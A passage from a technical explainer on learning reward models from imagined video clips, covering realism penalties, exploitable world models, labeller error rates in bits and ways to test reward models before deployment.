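With shooting, $z_2 = a_0 + a_1$, which can't exceed 2. The best clip takes two full steps and ends one unit short of the target.

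With collocation and $\lambda = 0$, the search sets $z_2$ to 3 directly. The intermediate position $z_1$ could be −50, and the actions have no effect. With a positive $\lambda$, the best clip takes two full steps but overshoots the predicted position by some amount $g$ each time. The search then maximises

$$-(2g - 1)^2 - \lambda g^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad g = \frac{2}{4 + \lambda}$$

The clip ends at 2.8 for $\lambda = 1$, at 2.2 for $\lambda = 16$ and at 2.04 for $\lambda = 96$. In this example, a larger penalty brings the result closer to shooting's. Reddy and colleagues label shooting "$\lambda = \infty$", but a literally infinite weight would make the search pick the most likely trajectory and ignore the acquisition score, whereas shooting maximises the acquisition score over the trajectories that the world model can produce.

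Collocation lets the program evaluate all steps in parallel and avoids passing the gradient through a long chain of predictions. But Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, found a serious weakness when they used it to plan with image-based world models. They took states far from a goal and changed each one slightly along the gradient. From the altered state, the world model predicted that the goal would be reached in a single step with no action. A dynamics penalty can't prevent such a jump, because the jump agrees with the model's prediction. Some other plans went straight through barriers.

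On a task of pushing a T-shaped block with 40-step plans, the collocation planner LatCo succeeded in 15 percent of trials, while the cross-entropy method, a form of shooting, succeeded in 61 percent. Psenka and colleagues reached 59 percent, in much less time, with GRASP, a modified form of collocation. GRASP blocks gradients through the world model's state inputs, adds noise to the states, and regularly runs the actions forward through the model to correct them. Without the forward runs, it succeeded in only 1.6 percent of trials. All these success rates were measured inside the learned world model, so they don't show how well the plans would work in reality.

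### What Car Racing needed

When Reddy and colleagues used the penalised search on Car Racing, the clips were incomprehensible even at high values of $\lambda$. They did not establish the cause, but the search may have exploited errors in the dynamics network, as in the planning experiments, or Adam may have failed to keep 50 free states consistent with one another. They made two changes in response.

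The first frame now came from the recordings instead of the search. Every clip therefore begins with a scene that a person can recognise.

The other change concerned the later frames. The search no longer chose the latent states freely. It kept the five means $\mu_k$ that the dynamics network predicts for each latent dimension, but replaced their predicted weights $\pi_k$ with weights $m_k$ of its own choosing. The program used these to compute the next value:

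$$z_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} m_k\, \mu_k$$

A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the five means, so if they run from −1 to 1, the search can produce any value in between but not 5. In the earlier example of a road that may bend left (−1) or right (1), ordinary shooting uses the expected next state, 0, which is neither bend. Because the search sets the weights itself, it can select either bend, and it can also explore an event to which the network assigns a low probability.

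The likelihood penalty then compares the chosen weights with the predicted ones through their cross-entropy, $H(m, \pi) = -\sum_k m_k \log \pi_k$. Putting all the weight on an outcome that the network rates at 50 percent costs 0.69, and choosing one rated at 1 percent costs 4.6. The log-likelihood term must therefore be

$$\log p(\tau) = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} H(m_t, \pi_t)$$

The appendix omits the minus sign here as well, which would reward the search for choosing improbable outcomes.

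Reddy and colleagues report that the new form was easier to optimise and produced more comprehensible clips, though they did not measure comprehensibility. For the main Car Racing experiments, they set $\lambda = \infty$ for all four acquisition functions, which by their definition leaves only the actions free once the first frame is given. In their published examples with $\lambda = 0$, most behaviours are similar but less realistic. In the novelty search, however, the car heads for the white void beyond the edge of the map.

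### Why a high likelihood is not enough

The penalty assumes that images with a higher likelihood are more realistic. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues tested this assumption on several kinds of generative model, including VAEs. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects such as dogs and trucks, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on celebrity faces also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that these models capture low-level statistics of images and miss much of their meaning.

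Part of the explanation is geometric. In a 32-dimensional standard normal distribution, a typical random vector lies about 5.7 units from the origin, even though the density at the origin is nine million times higher than at that distance. Only about 5 in a million random vectors fall within half that distance, because the region around the origin has so little volume. If the encoded training images are spread out in the same way, raising $\lambda$ pulls a latent vector towards a region with almost no training images.

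*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes a later proposal by Nalisnick and colleagues to treat an image as suspicious if its likelihood is too low or too high. The score is the distance between the image's log-likelihood and the average log-likelihood of held-out training data. A query search could minimise this distance instead of maximising likelihood, which would remove the pull towards the origin. However, in the 32-dimensional example, any vector about 5.7 units from the origin would pass the test, whatever it decodes into.

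Likelihood also favours simple images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihoods and found blank images, cartoons and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its likelihood. On a collection of faces, the likelihood estimates had a 97 percent correlation with the amount of information in the image.

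In reward learning, a strong likelihood penalty may favour clips that contain little for the labeller to judge. A road without a pothole is simpler than a road with one, and the next frame is easiest to predict when the car isn't moving.

A very low likelihood can still be a useful warning. In *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019), the low-density images from one generator looked strange, while the high-density ones looked typical. Among handwritten digits, though, the most likely were all simple 1s. *Resultant* (2024) still calls the failure of likelihood unresolved, and notes that image complexity can't explain it when the familiar and unfamiliar images are similarly complex. According to *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), several proposed fixes need class labels, examples of unfamiliar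 images or additional models.

These studies tested the likelihood of whole images, whereas most of ReQueST's penalty is based on the likelihood of each latent state given the previous one. The failures might be milder for these transitions, but a team that relies on the penalty should check the decoded clips by eye.

### Possible in the model but not in reality

Shooting keeps a trajectory consistent with the world model without a likelihood penalty, but the world model may be wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a maze whose world model lets it reach the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while the real route takes seven. A person asked which clip is better at the task may choose the faster one. The reward model then learns to favour the shortcut, and an agent that plans with the same world model will try to walk through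 the wall.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines this problem. A world model is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. For instance, the route through the wall might score higher than the route around it in the model, but lower in reality. The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the set of policies is rich enough and the two rankings differ at all, apart from trivial cases where every policy is equally good. This holds even if the set is limited to nearly optimal policies. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change improves the policy in the model but makes it worse in reality, the policies before and after the change form the required pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings must be the same.

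The theorem doesn't say how much harm the mistaken ranking does. For this, the study calculates a safe horizon, which is how far ahead an agent can plan before the model and reality can strongly disagree. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any event at the next step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the disagreement that the designer accepts. The safe horizon is

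$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1 + \varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1 - \varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If the designer accepts a disagreement worth one step of full reward, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model with an error of at most 1 percent is then safe over a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 50 steps, the length of a Car Racing clip, requires an error of at most 0.04 percent.

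These are worst-case figures for environments with a finite number of states. The error $\delta$ comes from the worst state and action, even if no policy ever reaches them, and nobody can measure it for an image-based model. The formula does show why long clips are risky, since for small errors, doubling the horizon requires a model about four times as accurate.

### Avoiding uncertain predictions

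One remedy is to keep the search away from places where the world model is unreliable. Bhamidipaty and colleagues summarise several methods that do this for agents that learn from fixed recordings. MOPO trains an ensemble of dynamics models and subtracts their disagreement from the predicted reward. MOReL ends an imagined trajectory once the uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar states and actions without measuring uncertainty directly.

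ReQueST could subtract a similar penalty from its acquisition score:

$$J(\tau) - \kappa \sum_{t} u(z_t, a_t)$$

where $u$ is the disagreement among the dynamics models and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search would then look for clips on which the reward networks disagree but the dynamics models agree. Suppose that two clips of a car at the edge of the road both have a reward disagreement of 0.3. In one clip, the dynamics models agree on where the car goes next, and in the other they predict different positions. The penalty would favour the first clip, which is more likely to show something that could really happen.

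A strong penalty would exclude some of the most valuable questions, those about rare and dangerous situations, because neither kind of network has much training data on them. Like the reward networks, the dynamics models may all make the same mistake. Training several world models as large as the one for the 3D arena would also take a lot of compute.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead tries to make the world model harder to exploit. For each recorded trajectory, the method perturbs the latent states and actions in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model on the perturbed version. This made the planning objective smoother and the search for actions more stable. The method needs no new recordings, but it can't teach the model about an obstacle that never appears in the existing ones.

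### Repairing the world model with human judgements

RENEW, from July 2026, uses people's knowledge of what is physically possible. Instead of asking which clip is better at the task, it asks which is more realistic. The answers train the dynamics model:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on the available recordings.
2. Find the states in which their predictions disagree most.
3. Imagine short trajectories from those states, with random actions.
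4. Ask a person which of two trajectories is more plausible.
5. Adjust the dynamics models to make the preferred one more likely, and repeat from step 2.

Step 5 uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a trajectory's log-likelihood in place of its total reward. RENEW compares single steps. If the model assigns probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ to two outcomes, the predicted chance that a person finds the first more plausible is $p_1/(p_1 + p_2)$. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the agent stopping at a wall and 0.6 to it passing through, the predicted chance that a person finds stopping more plausible is 14 percent. If the person chooses stopping, the loss is 1.95, and training makes stopping more likely relative to passing through.

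A comparison contains much less information than a recorded transition, which shows the complete next state. Training a model from scratch therefore took up to 1 million comparisons in simple grid games to match or improve on a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. In a second experiment, models with some initial training received 100,000 comparisons. On a small sliding-tile puzzle, RENEW reduced the error from 1.32 to 0.21, compared with 0.42 for randomly chosen starting states. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the model, but choosing starting states at random made it worse.

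Repairing an existing model took far fewer labels. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained each member of an ensemble of maze models on 500 transitions, then used 1,600 comparisons to correct the models. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, the share of correct predictions rose from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, or to 93.2 percent when the comparisons were chosen at random. In the largest mazes, it rose from 87.9 to 94.9 percent. The program picked the most plausible of four outcomes each time, which gave three comparisons, so a person would need to make only about 530 choices.

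In these experiments, however, a program gave the feedback instead of a person. It compared each prediction with the true outcome and always answered correctly, which the researchers acknowledge is effectively a weaker form of supervised learning. The games also used small grids or a few numerical variables instead of camera images. On two control tasks with continuous states, RENEW did worse than random choice in one setting and better in another.

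In an image-based version, labellers would have to tell impossible events from ordinary blur, and small errors of distance or speed would be hard to notice. They could still reject clips that show something obviously impossible, such as a car passing through a wall. Rejecting these clips would keep them out of the reward model's training data, but the planner could still choose a route through the wall unless someone also corrected the world model.

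## Trading realism against informativeness

Any constraint that excludes unrealistic queries also excludes some informative ones. For example, the world model may assign low probability to a pothole that the reward model needs to learn about. How much realism a team should require depends on how valuable an answer would be.

A question helps if the reward model is unsure of the answer, the person can answer correctly, and the answer matters in situations the agent will face. The acquisition functions mostly address the first condition, while realism affects the other two. A clip of static fails the second condition because nobody can judge it. A clip of a car in the white void beyond the Car Racing map is easy to judge, since the car has left the road, but the answer is of little use if no agent drives there.

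### The worth of an answer in bits

Take a person who has to say whether a clip is safe. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to "unsafe", and let $e$ be the chance that the person misreads the clip and gives the wrong answer. The person then answers "unsafe" with probability $q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$, and the answer carries this much information about the correct label:

$$I = h(q) - h(e), \qquad h(x) = -x \log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

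The first term is the uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that comes only from misreading.

Suppose a search without a realism penalty produces a clip on which the reward model is split 50/50, but the picture is so distorted that people misread it 30 percent of the time. Then $q$ is 0.5, and the answer yields $1 - 0.881 = 0.119$ bits. For a more realistic clip, the reward model's prediction is 80/20 and people misread it 2 percent of the time. Here $q$ is 0.788, and the answer yields $0.745 - 0.141 = 0.604$ bits. The distorted clip yields about a fifth as much information, and would be the better question only if people misread it less than about 8 percent of the time.

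As the reward model learns, the distorted clip can become the more informative one. Once the model predicts 98/2 for the realistic clip, the answer about that clip yields only 0.10 bits, slightly less than the answer about the distorted one. Choosing realistic clips therefore sacrifices little information early on, when the model has much to learn from ordinary clips, and more later.

ReQueST's disagreement score doesn't include the person's error rate, $e$. In the earlier example of two networks that give a transition a 90 and a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, the score was 0.37 nats. If the person misreads 30 percent of such clips, the answer provides only 0.05 nats of information about which network is right. A team that knew $e$ could correct for this by replacing each network's prediction $p_i$ with $p_i(1-e) + (1-p_i)e$ before computing the disagreement.

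Letting people decline to answer also helps. A person could have an error rate of 30 percent because they can't read 60 percent of the clips and guess wrong on half of those. With a "cannot tell" button, the same person would answer the readable 40 percent correctly and skip the rest. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, this gives an average of 0.4 bits per clip, more than three times as much as with guessing.

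The third condition needs to weight each mistake by the harm it would do. Suppose a car would come to a certain kerb once in 10 drives, where a wrong reward does 1 unit of harm, and to a ditch once in 1,000 drives, where it does 100 units. Both mistakes do an average of 0.1 units of harm per drive, so equally informative answers about them are equally valuable. But if the kerb and the ditch appear in the recordings in the same proportions, the likelihood penalty is $\lambda \ln 100$, or $4.6\lambda$, larger for the ditch clip than for the kerb clip.

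A higher realism weight makes clips easier to interpret, which is always useful, but it also makes them more like the recordings, which helps only if the important cases are common there.

### ReQueST's sweep of λ

Reddy and colleagues compared reward models trained on queries with different values of $\lambda$ and reported that the best trade-off varied across domains.

| Domain | Best setting | What the person would have to judge | Training and test conditions |
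|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | an intermediate value | a generated digit | different digits |
| 2D navigation | $\lambda = 0$ | two coordinates | different starting corners |
| Car Racing | shooting ($\lambda = \infty$) | generated driving | the same |

The calculation in bits would predict the MNIST result. The search can leave the region where the decoder produces digits if there is no penalty, but a very strong penalty restricts it to the most typical images, which the classifier can often already classify.

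In navigation, the researchers tried only the two extremes, so we can't tell whether a moderate penalty would have worked better than either. The task also needs unrealistic queries, because each query was a single jump and no jump that obeyed the dynamics could have reached the trap. Unrealistic jumps were also no harder to read, because any pair of coordinates is a valid position and a program can label it exactly.

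In Car Racing, by contrast, an unrealistic sequence of frames may be impossible to interpret. There is also less reason to search beyond the behaviour in the recordings, because the same random generator produces the training and test tracks. Most of the example clips that Reddy and colleagues published for $\lambda = 0$ show behaviour similar to that in the realistic ones, which suggests that relaxing the realism restraint would gain little.

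The three domains differ in too many ways to establish a rule, but their results are consistent with the expectation that more realism is better for long image sequences and less is better when recordings differ greatly from deployment. For a project with both conditions, such as a robot that learns from warehouse recordings and will work in a hospital, the sweep would support both more realism and less.

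### When training and test conditions match

In the navigation task, when the researchers tested the reward models from the corner where the agent had trained, models that learned from imagined queries did the same as or worse than those that learned from real trajectories.

Real trajectories automatically meet two of the three conditions there, because they show possible behaviour in the places where the agent acts. An imagined query has to be more informative to be worth using, but many of ReQueST's navigation queries were informative about places that an agent starting beside the goal rarely visits. Of the four searches, the one for low reward ended inside the trap and the one for novelty ended in the corners of the map, so up to half of the labels would have been of little use to such an agent.

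The training and test conditions also matched in Car Racing, but ReQueST did much better than the methods that learn from real driving. In the chart published by Leike and Reddy, its reward peaks at about 1,700, while theirs stays below 1,000. The likely reason is that a planner compares many possible drives at every bend, including some that end on the grass beside the road, and needs a sensible reward for all of them. Recordings of the agent's own driving seldom showed the grass.

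Even when the environment matches, real clips are therefore sufficient only if they contain the outcomes that the planner will compare. If they do, and they are safe to collect, a team gains little by generating blurrier versions.

### What simulated users leave out

All of these results come from simulated users. According to the description of the published code, *ReQueST* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), a synthetic oracle supplied the labels in every experiment, including MNIST. The lack of human users matters more for realism than for other questions, because one argument for realistic clips is that people struggle with unrealistic ones.

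It is also unclear how a program can label an imagined clip. For real driving, the game can compute the correct label from the car's position and the tiles it has visited, but a generated frame has no such record. Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that the game's reward function doesn't correspond to the learned simulator, so they recruited real users. They describe ReQueST's simulated user as a reward model trained on many expert and random drives in the real game.

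The "correct" label for an imagined frame was then another neural network's prediction. That network was most reliable on frames similar to real ones and had to extrapolate on others, but it never output "cannot tell". If it took latent states as input, as ReQueST's own reward model did, a blurred picture wouldn't have affected its predictions.

This makes the Car Racing sweep hard to interpret. Low values of $\lambda$ may have done badly because the queries were uninformative, or because the queries fell in regions where the simulated user's labels were wrong. A person might label some of those clips more accurately, because they can recognise grass in odd colours, and others less accurately, because they can't make anything out. The navigation result doesn't have this problem, but that task doesn't use images.

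Rahtz and colleagues told their human labellers to score blurred frames as zero, the same label as for frames without an apple. The data therefore don't distinguish frames with no apple from frames too blurred to judge, and a reward model trained on them may treat blur itself as neutral.

### Questions near a decision boundary

The search for disagreement favours clips near the border between two labels, and people had trouble labelling such examples long before ReQueST. In *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle is Used*, Baum and Lang (1992) trained a neural network on handwritten characters. They generated images near the network's decision boundary and asked people to name them. Many of the images were hybrids with no recognisable character, so nobody could label them. The study is still a standard argument for choosing questions from real examples instead of synthesising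 them.

Interpolating between images in raw pixel space can produce unrealistic results. Halfway between a 3 and a 7, each pixel is the average of its values in the two images, so both digits appear at half strength. A decoder that has learned what digits look like can produce a coherent shape at the halfway point instead.

Huijser and van Gemert (2017) used this ability in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*. Their program draws a line through a generative model's latent space, crossing the classifier's current boundary, and decodes points along the line into a row of images. The person marks where in the row one class turns into the other, rather than labeling individual images. On three image datasets, the marked boundaries improved the classifier more than ordinary labels did, and people could mark them effectively.

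Part of the gain comes from the form of the question. A person marking where a row of 16 images changes has 17 possible answers, including before the first image and after the last, so a precise mark provides up to $\log_2 17 = 4.1$ bits. If the person can only narrow the change down to three neighbouring places, the answer still provides about 2.5 bits. Labelling one ambiguous image would provide at most one bit, and probably much less.

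In the same way, ReQueST could decode a row of driving clips in which the car ends up closer and closer to the grass, and a person would mark the first unsafe one. Nobody would have to judge a borderline clip in isolation. The method requires that only one thing changes along the row. If the bend also gets sharper, the mark won't show whether the car's position or the bend made the clip unsafe.

Better generators fix unreadable images but not ambiguous situations. Two people labelled 600 pairs of imagined driving clips for Kazantzidis and colleagues. Excluding pairs that either person skipped, they disagreed on 6 of 293 pairs (2 percent) in which at least one clip showed something unsafe, and on 22 of 97 pairs (23 percent) in which both cars stayed on the road. Most disagreements were about debatable driving, such as a car that veers slightly towards the grass and quickly corrects, or one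 that takes a bend close to the kerb.

These disagreement rates let us estimate how many bits of information an answer provides. If two people each err independently with probability $e$, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. A disagreement rate of 2 percent implies an error rate of about 1 percent, and 23 percent implies about 13 percent. When the prediction is 50/50, an answer would provide 0.92 bits in the first group and 0.44 in the second. These figures are rough because the labellers could also rate two clips as equal, and they may overstate the information if both people misread a clip in the same way.

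Some of the disagreement came from different standards rather than error. The second labeller treated most borderline cases at the edge of the road as safe, while the first either called them unsafe or skipped them. The car that learned from the second labeller also stayed off the grass, but approached it slightly more often. Answers to queries near the boundary therefore partly reflect how cautious each labeller is, which is useful for learning what a single user wants. But if a team of labellers apply different standards, more such queries won't make the reward model more certain until the team agrees on a rule.

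### The case for easy questions

A different approach is to look for questions that people find easy. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık et al., 2019) starts from earlier findings that difficult questions frustrate users, that people want to be able to express uncertainty, and that every question takes time and effort. Its method for learning from comparisons therefore also includes an "About Equal" answer and decides when to stop asking.

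The approach also depends on what the program maximises. Volume removal, a popular criterion, selects questions whose answers eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible. When people's answers are noisy, each answer only lowers the weight of the candidates it contradicts, and the criterion can then select useless questions.

Two candidate reward functions might each have a weight of 0.5. For a pair of nearly identical clips, both predict that the person will choose at random. Either answer halves both weights, so the total falls from 1 to 0.5, but their relative weights don't change. For a pair of clearly different clips, one candidate gives the first clip a 90 percent chance of being chosen and the other gives it 10 percent. If the person chooses the first clip, the weights become 0.45 and 0.05, and the total is again 0.5. Volume removal therefore scores the two pairs equally.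 Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that the person's choice would have under each candidate, so it gives the nearly identical pair 0 bits and the different pair 0.53.

ReQueST's disagreement score would also be zero for the identical pair. But it scores a sharp clip and a blurry one the same if the networks make the same predictions for both. The easy-questions view suggests lowering the blurry clip's score to account for the person's added uncertainty in judging it. A realism penalty does this only indirectly, since a clip can be likely under the world model and still be hard to judge.

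Easier comparisons also save time. In the driving study by Kazantzidis and colleagues, people took 7.1 seconds per comparison on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5 seconds, so some comparisons must have taken far longer than others. A comparison that takes 14 seconds must provide twice as much information as one that takes 7 to be as worthwhile. Adding an "equal" button, so that people weren't forced to guess, raised the average only to 7.4 seconds.

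A program that chooses clips for people to label risks choosing only those with obvious labels. A clip of a car in the middle of a field is easy for a person to label, but the reward model can soon predict the label just as well. The best clips are those that a person can label at a glance but the reward model can't yet label correctly. Such clips exist because people know things that the existing labels don't cover. For example, people can recognise a pothole even if no labelled clip has contained one.

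### Staying near the current policy

Another line of research focuses on the third condition. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that queries chosen to improve a reward model overall may do little for the agent that learns from it. For example, if a simulated robot can barely stand, comparing two running styles may improve the reward model's average accuracy across all behaviour, but the robot won't run for a long time. Its next improvement depends on the reward model distinguishing a good first step from a stumble.

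One remedy is to choose queries from the agent's most recent behaviour and give that behaviour more influence when training the policy. On simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, agents trained this way needed fewer human answers to reach the same performance. The result suggests one reason why choosing the most uncertain comparisons sometimes did worse than choosing at random in Christiano and colleagues' work.

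Clips of the agent's recent behaviour seldom show rare dangers. If the agent comes near a cliff in one clip out of 1,000, there is a 61 percent chance that 500 randomly chosen clips contain no cliff. The reward model could then be accurate for nearly everything the agent does and still give the edge of the cliff an ordinary reward. And if a clip shows a fall, the agent has already fallen, which a method for safe learning is supposed to prevent.

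A world model weakens this conflict because it can generate clips near the current policy without any risk. ReQueST's search for high predicted reward does roughly this, since it shows the person what a planner would try next. Its search for low predicted reward instead produces clips of what the current plan avoids. In Car Racing, removing the low-reward search did the most harm, which counts against relying on near-policy queries alone.

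For an agent that plans, the relevant clips also include behavior it considers but doesn't carry out. In the 3D arena, the agent considered 128 action sequences for each plan and executed only the start of one. If the reward model had overrated any of the other 127, the planner might have chosen that one instead. A sample of the sequences considered, weighted towards those with high predicted reward, would cover more of the relevant mistakes than a recording of the agent's actual path.

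In the driving study, ReQueST's clips were less varied than those a person made by driving in the learned simulator, but Kazantzidis and colleagues found a few groups of states that only ReQueST's clips covered. They think these are probably rare situations that the agent doesn't need to prioritise. That may be true of Car Racing, but a rare situation can still be harmful. They suggest training on human-made clips first, then running one or a few rounds of automatic search to fill the gaps.

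### Choosing λ for a new project

No published value of $\lambda$ carries over from one project to another, and such a value is unlikely because acquisition functions differ in scale. A team can instead measure the trade-off on a few clips before paying for the rest.

1. **Estimate the expected shift.** List the situations the agent may meet after deployment and check how often they appear in the recordings. If they are common, start with shooting or a high $\lambda$. If some are rare but present, first try starting clips from the frames that show them, which makes the queries more relevant without making them less realistic. Lower $\lambda$ only if this is not enough. If a situation is missing altogether, the world model needs new recordings, because no value of $\lambda$ can tell it how an unknown object behaves.

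2. **Generate pilot clips.** For each acquisition function, produce clips at several settings, from no penalty to shooting. Add some real recordings that have passed through the encoder and decoder. With four functions, five settings and 30 clips for each combination, the pilot has 600 clips. At the 7.1 seconds that a comparison took in the driving study, 600 comparisons would take each labeller about 71 minutes.

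3. **Have at least two people label all of them independently.** Give them separate buttons for "I can't make out what happens" and "I have no clear preference". Kazantzidis and colleagues used one button for both. Their labellers skipped clips with artefacts, but also perfectly readable pairs, such as a car returning from the grass beside one driving onto it, because any answer might have misled the reward model. Many skips of the first kind call for a better picture, while many of the second kind call for a different question.

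4. **Estimate the error rate.** For decoded recordings, compare the labels with those that people give to the original video. For imagined clips, which have no original, use the disagreement between labellers. Thirty clips are enough to distinguish an error rate of 5 percent from one of 30 percent, but not from one of 10.

5. **Compute the information per clip.** If people skip a share $s$ of the clips, the average is $(1-s)\,[h(q) - h(e)]$. Divide by the labelling time if it differs much between settings, and exclude clips of situations that the agent can't encounter.

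The following figures, invented for illustration, show how the result might look for the disagreement search.

| Setting | Reward model's prediction | Unreadable | Misread | Bits per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50/50 | 50% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Weak penalty | 60/40 | 20% | 8% | 0.46 |
| Strong penalty | 80/20 | 5% | 2% | 0.57 |
| Shooting | 90/10 | 3% | 2% | 0.37 |

Here the strong penalty is best, and the weak one is nearly as good. With no penalty, the search finds the most uncertain predictions but wastes most of the labeller's time. The calculation assumes that the reward model's uncertainty is ignorance that a label can remove, so a team with an ensemble should use the corrected disagreement score instead of $h(q) - h(e)$.

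The other searches need their own settings. Reddy and colleagues used a weight on realism ten times smaller for novelty than for disagreement on MNIST, but in Car Racing the unrestrained novelty search went to the void, so the weight may need to go up or down depending on the environment. The search for high reward should prioritise realism because it previews what the planner will do, and the planner is constrained by the world model. Shooting is the natural choice for this search. The search for low reward can include less likely events, as long as people can still recognise them.

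Mistakes about those events are especially harmful. Kazantzidis and colleagues falsified some of the answers used to train their reward models. The model that also used people's safety reasons lost only a little performance when 60 percent of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong. When the wrong answers were about pairs with an unsafe clip, it partly withstood error rates up to about 10 percent but failed above 15 percent. A team could therefore rule out any setting at which labellers misread more than a few percent of the unsafe clips, however informative the other clips seem.

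The team should repeat a smaller version of the pilot as labelling proceeds, because a lower $\lambda$ may become worthwhile once the reward model can predict the answers to most realistic clips. If people can't interpret the clips at the lower setting, further labelling will add little at that point, and the time is better spent improving the world model or recording new situations.

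## Testing the reward model, planning with it and tracing failures

The simplest test of a reward model is to let an agent act on it and watch, but this risks the accidents that imagined clips are meant to prevent. A team could instead run the agent inside the world model for whole episodes and count its mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues consider this the right test in principle, but it needs a world model that stays coherent for a full episode and closely matches the real environment. Their world model did neither, so they tested the parts separately.

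### Held-out labels

The usual test is to keep some labels out of training and measure how well the model predicts them. A random choice of test clips can miss important situations that are rare. In the 3D arena, about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple. A random tenth of those 500 clips would have about a one-in-three chance of including none of the 10.

Rahtz and colleagues therefore divided the labelled frames into three groups by their sketched values and set aside part of each group. Frames at 0.7 or above counted as close to an apple, frames at −0.5 or below as close to a hazard, and the rest as neither.

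The groups also need separate scores. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.30 near apples, 0.20 near hazards and 0.01 elsewhere. If 2 percent of the frames are near apples and 3 percent are near hazards, the overall error is only about 0.02. Giving each group equal weight raises it to 0.17, which better reflects the model's poor predictions near apples and hazards, where accuracy matters.

If the data is split by frame, neighbouring frames of one clip can end up in both the training and test sets. They look nearly the same and have nearly the same label, so a network that had memorised the clip would do well on the test. It is safer to put all of a clip's frames in the same set and make sure the test set has enough clips of every situation. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards for robot arms from images, is tested on separately collected trajectories, and its predictions are compared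 with a hand-written reward. A project that relies on human labels has no hand-written reward to compare against, but it can still collect its test clips separately.

### False positives

A classifier's false-positive rate (how often it labels a neutral or unsafe state as good) is also useful. Reddy and colleagues measured this rate on 100 expert and 100 random trajectories, so the test covered both skilled behaviour and mistakes.

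Even a low error rate can be harmful, because a planner picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward out of many. Suppose 1 percent of imagined action sequences contain a mistake that lifts their predicted reward above that of every good sequence. A planner that compares 128 independent sequences has a 72 percent chance of including at least one flawed sequence, and whenever it does, it will choose a flawed one. If it plans 18 times per episode, about 13 of its plans will be wrong.

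A random test set reveals little of this, so a team should also search for the trajectories that the reward model rates highest. ReQueST generates such trajectories as training queries, so the user can inspect them before any agent uses the reward model to choose actions.

The team should repeat the search after the last round of training, since the new labels may have shifted the errors to other inputs instead of removing them. The team should also start the search from many different frames, because a gradient search that starts from a frame of a straight road may never find a mistake that only occurs beside an obstacle.

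### Driving with the predicted reward on screen

Rahtz and colleagues also used a keyboard to explore the imagined arena while a graph showed the predicted reward. They could check whether the reward responded consistently to apples, and whether it responded to the apple behind the closed gate. Under the labelling guide, the predicted reward should rise as the agent approaches an apple, fall to zero when the apple leaves the picture, and drop to −1 near the edge.

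This method lets a tester investigate questions as they arise. If the reward dips halfway to an apple, the tester can back up, approach from another side and see whether the dip returns. The researchers got a stronger signal from this than from any of their other tests, but a person can't drive through the arena for every model in a large comparison of training settings.

### Why the test loss predicted so little

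Rahtz and colleagues found that a reward model's test loss correlated relatively poorly with the agent's performance, although they don't give a figure. This is a problem for large comparisons, where a team would like to train many reward models and keep the one with the lowest test loss. They suggest two main reasons for the poor correlation.

One limitation is that the test frames don't reflect how the deployed agent moves. They came from random action sequences and from searches for very high or low predicted reward, so a model can do well on them and badly on the frames the agent reaches.

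The other is the quality of the labels, combined with the apple bonus. The agent receives this bonus only if the predicted reward reaches 0.7 and then drops. Suppose the sketch has a value of 0.75 at the closest point to an apple. A network that predicts 0.69 there has a squared error of 0.0036, and its agent gets no bonus for eating the apple. A network that predicts 0.95 has a squared error of 0.04, eleven times as large, but its agent gets the bonus, so the network with the lower error is less useful here. The bonus is also sensitive to the exact heights in the sketches, which varied from sketch to sketch.

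The researchers tried to build a better test set by walking straight towards apples in the imagined arena from far away and carefully sketching the rewards themselves. They gave this up because it would have taken too long for all six versions of the arena, though they later judged that it would probably have been the most principled solution. A project with one environment would need only a sixth of the work.

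In the end, the researchers chose the reward model's training settings by running agents in the real arena and comparing their performance. They acknowledge that a real-world project couldn't do this. The study's count of accidents before deployment covers only the contractors' mistakes, so it leaves out any accidents in these trial runs. A team that had to choose its settings without trial runs might also end up with a worse agent.

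### Features that merely accompany success

A reward model may also predict the labels correctly for the wrong reason. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so "run to the right" and "get the coin" fit the same data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake "reward confusion".

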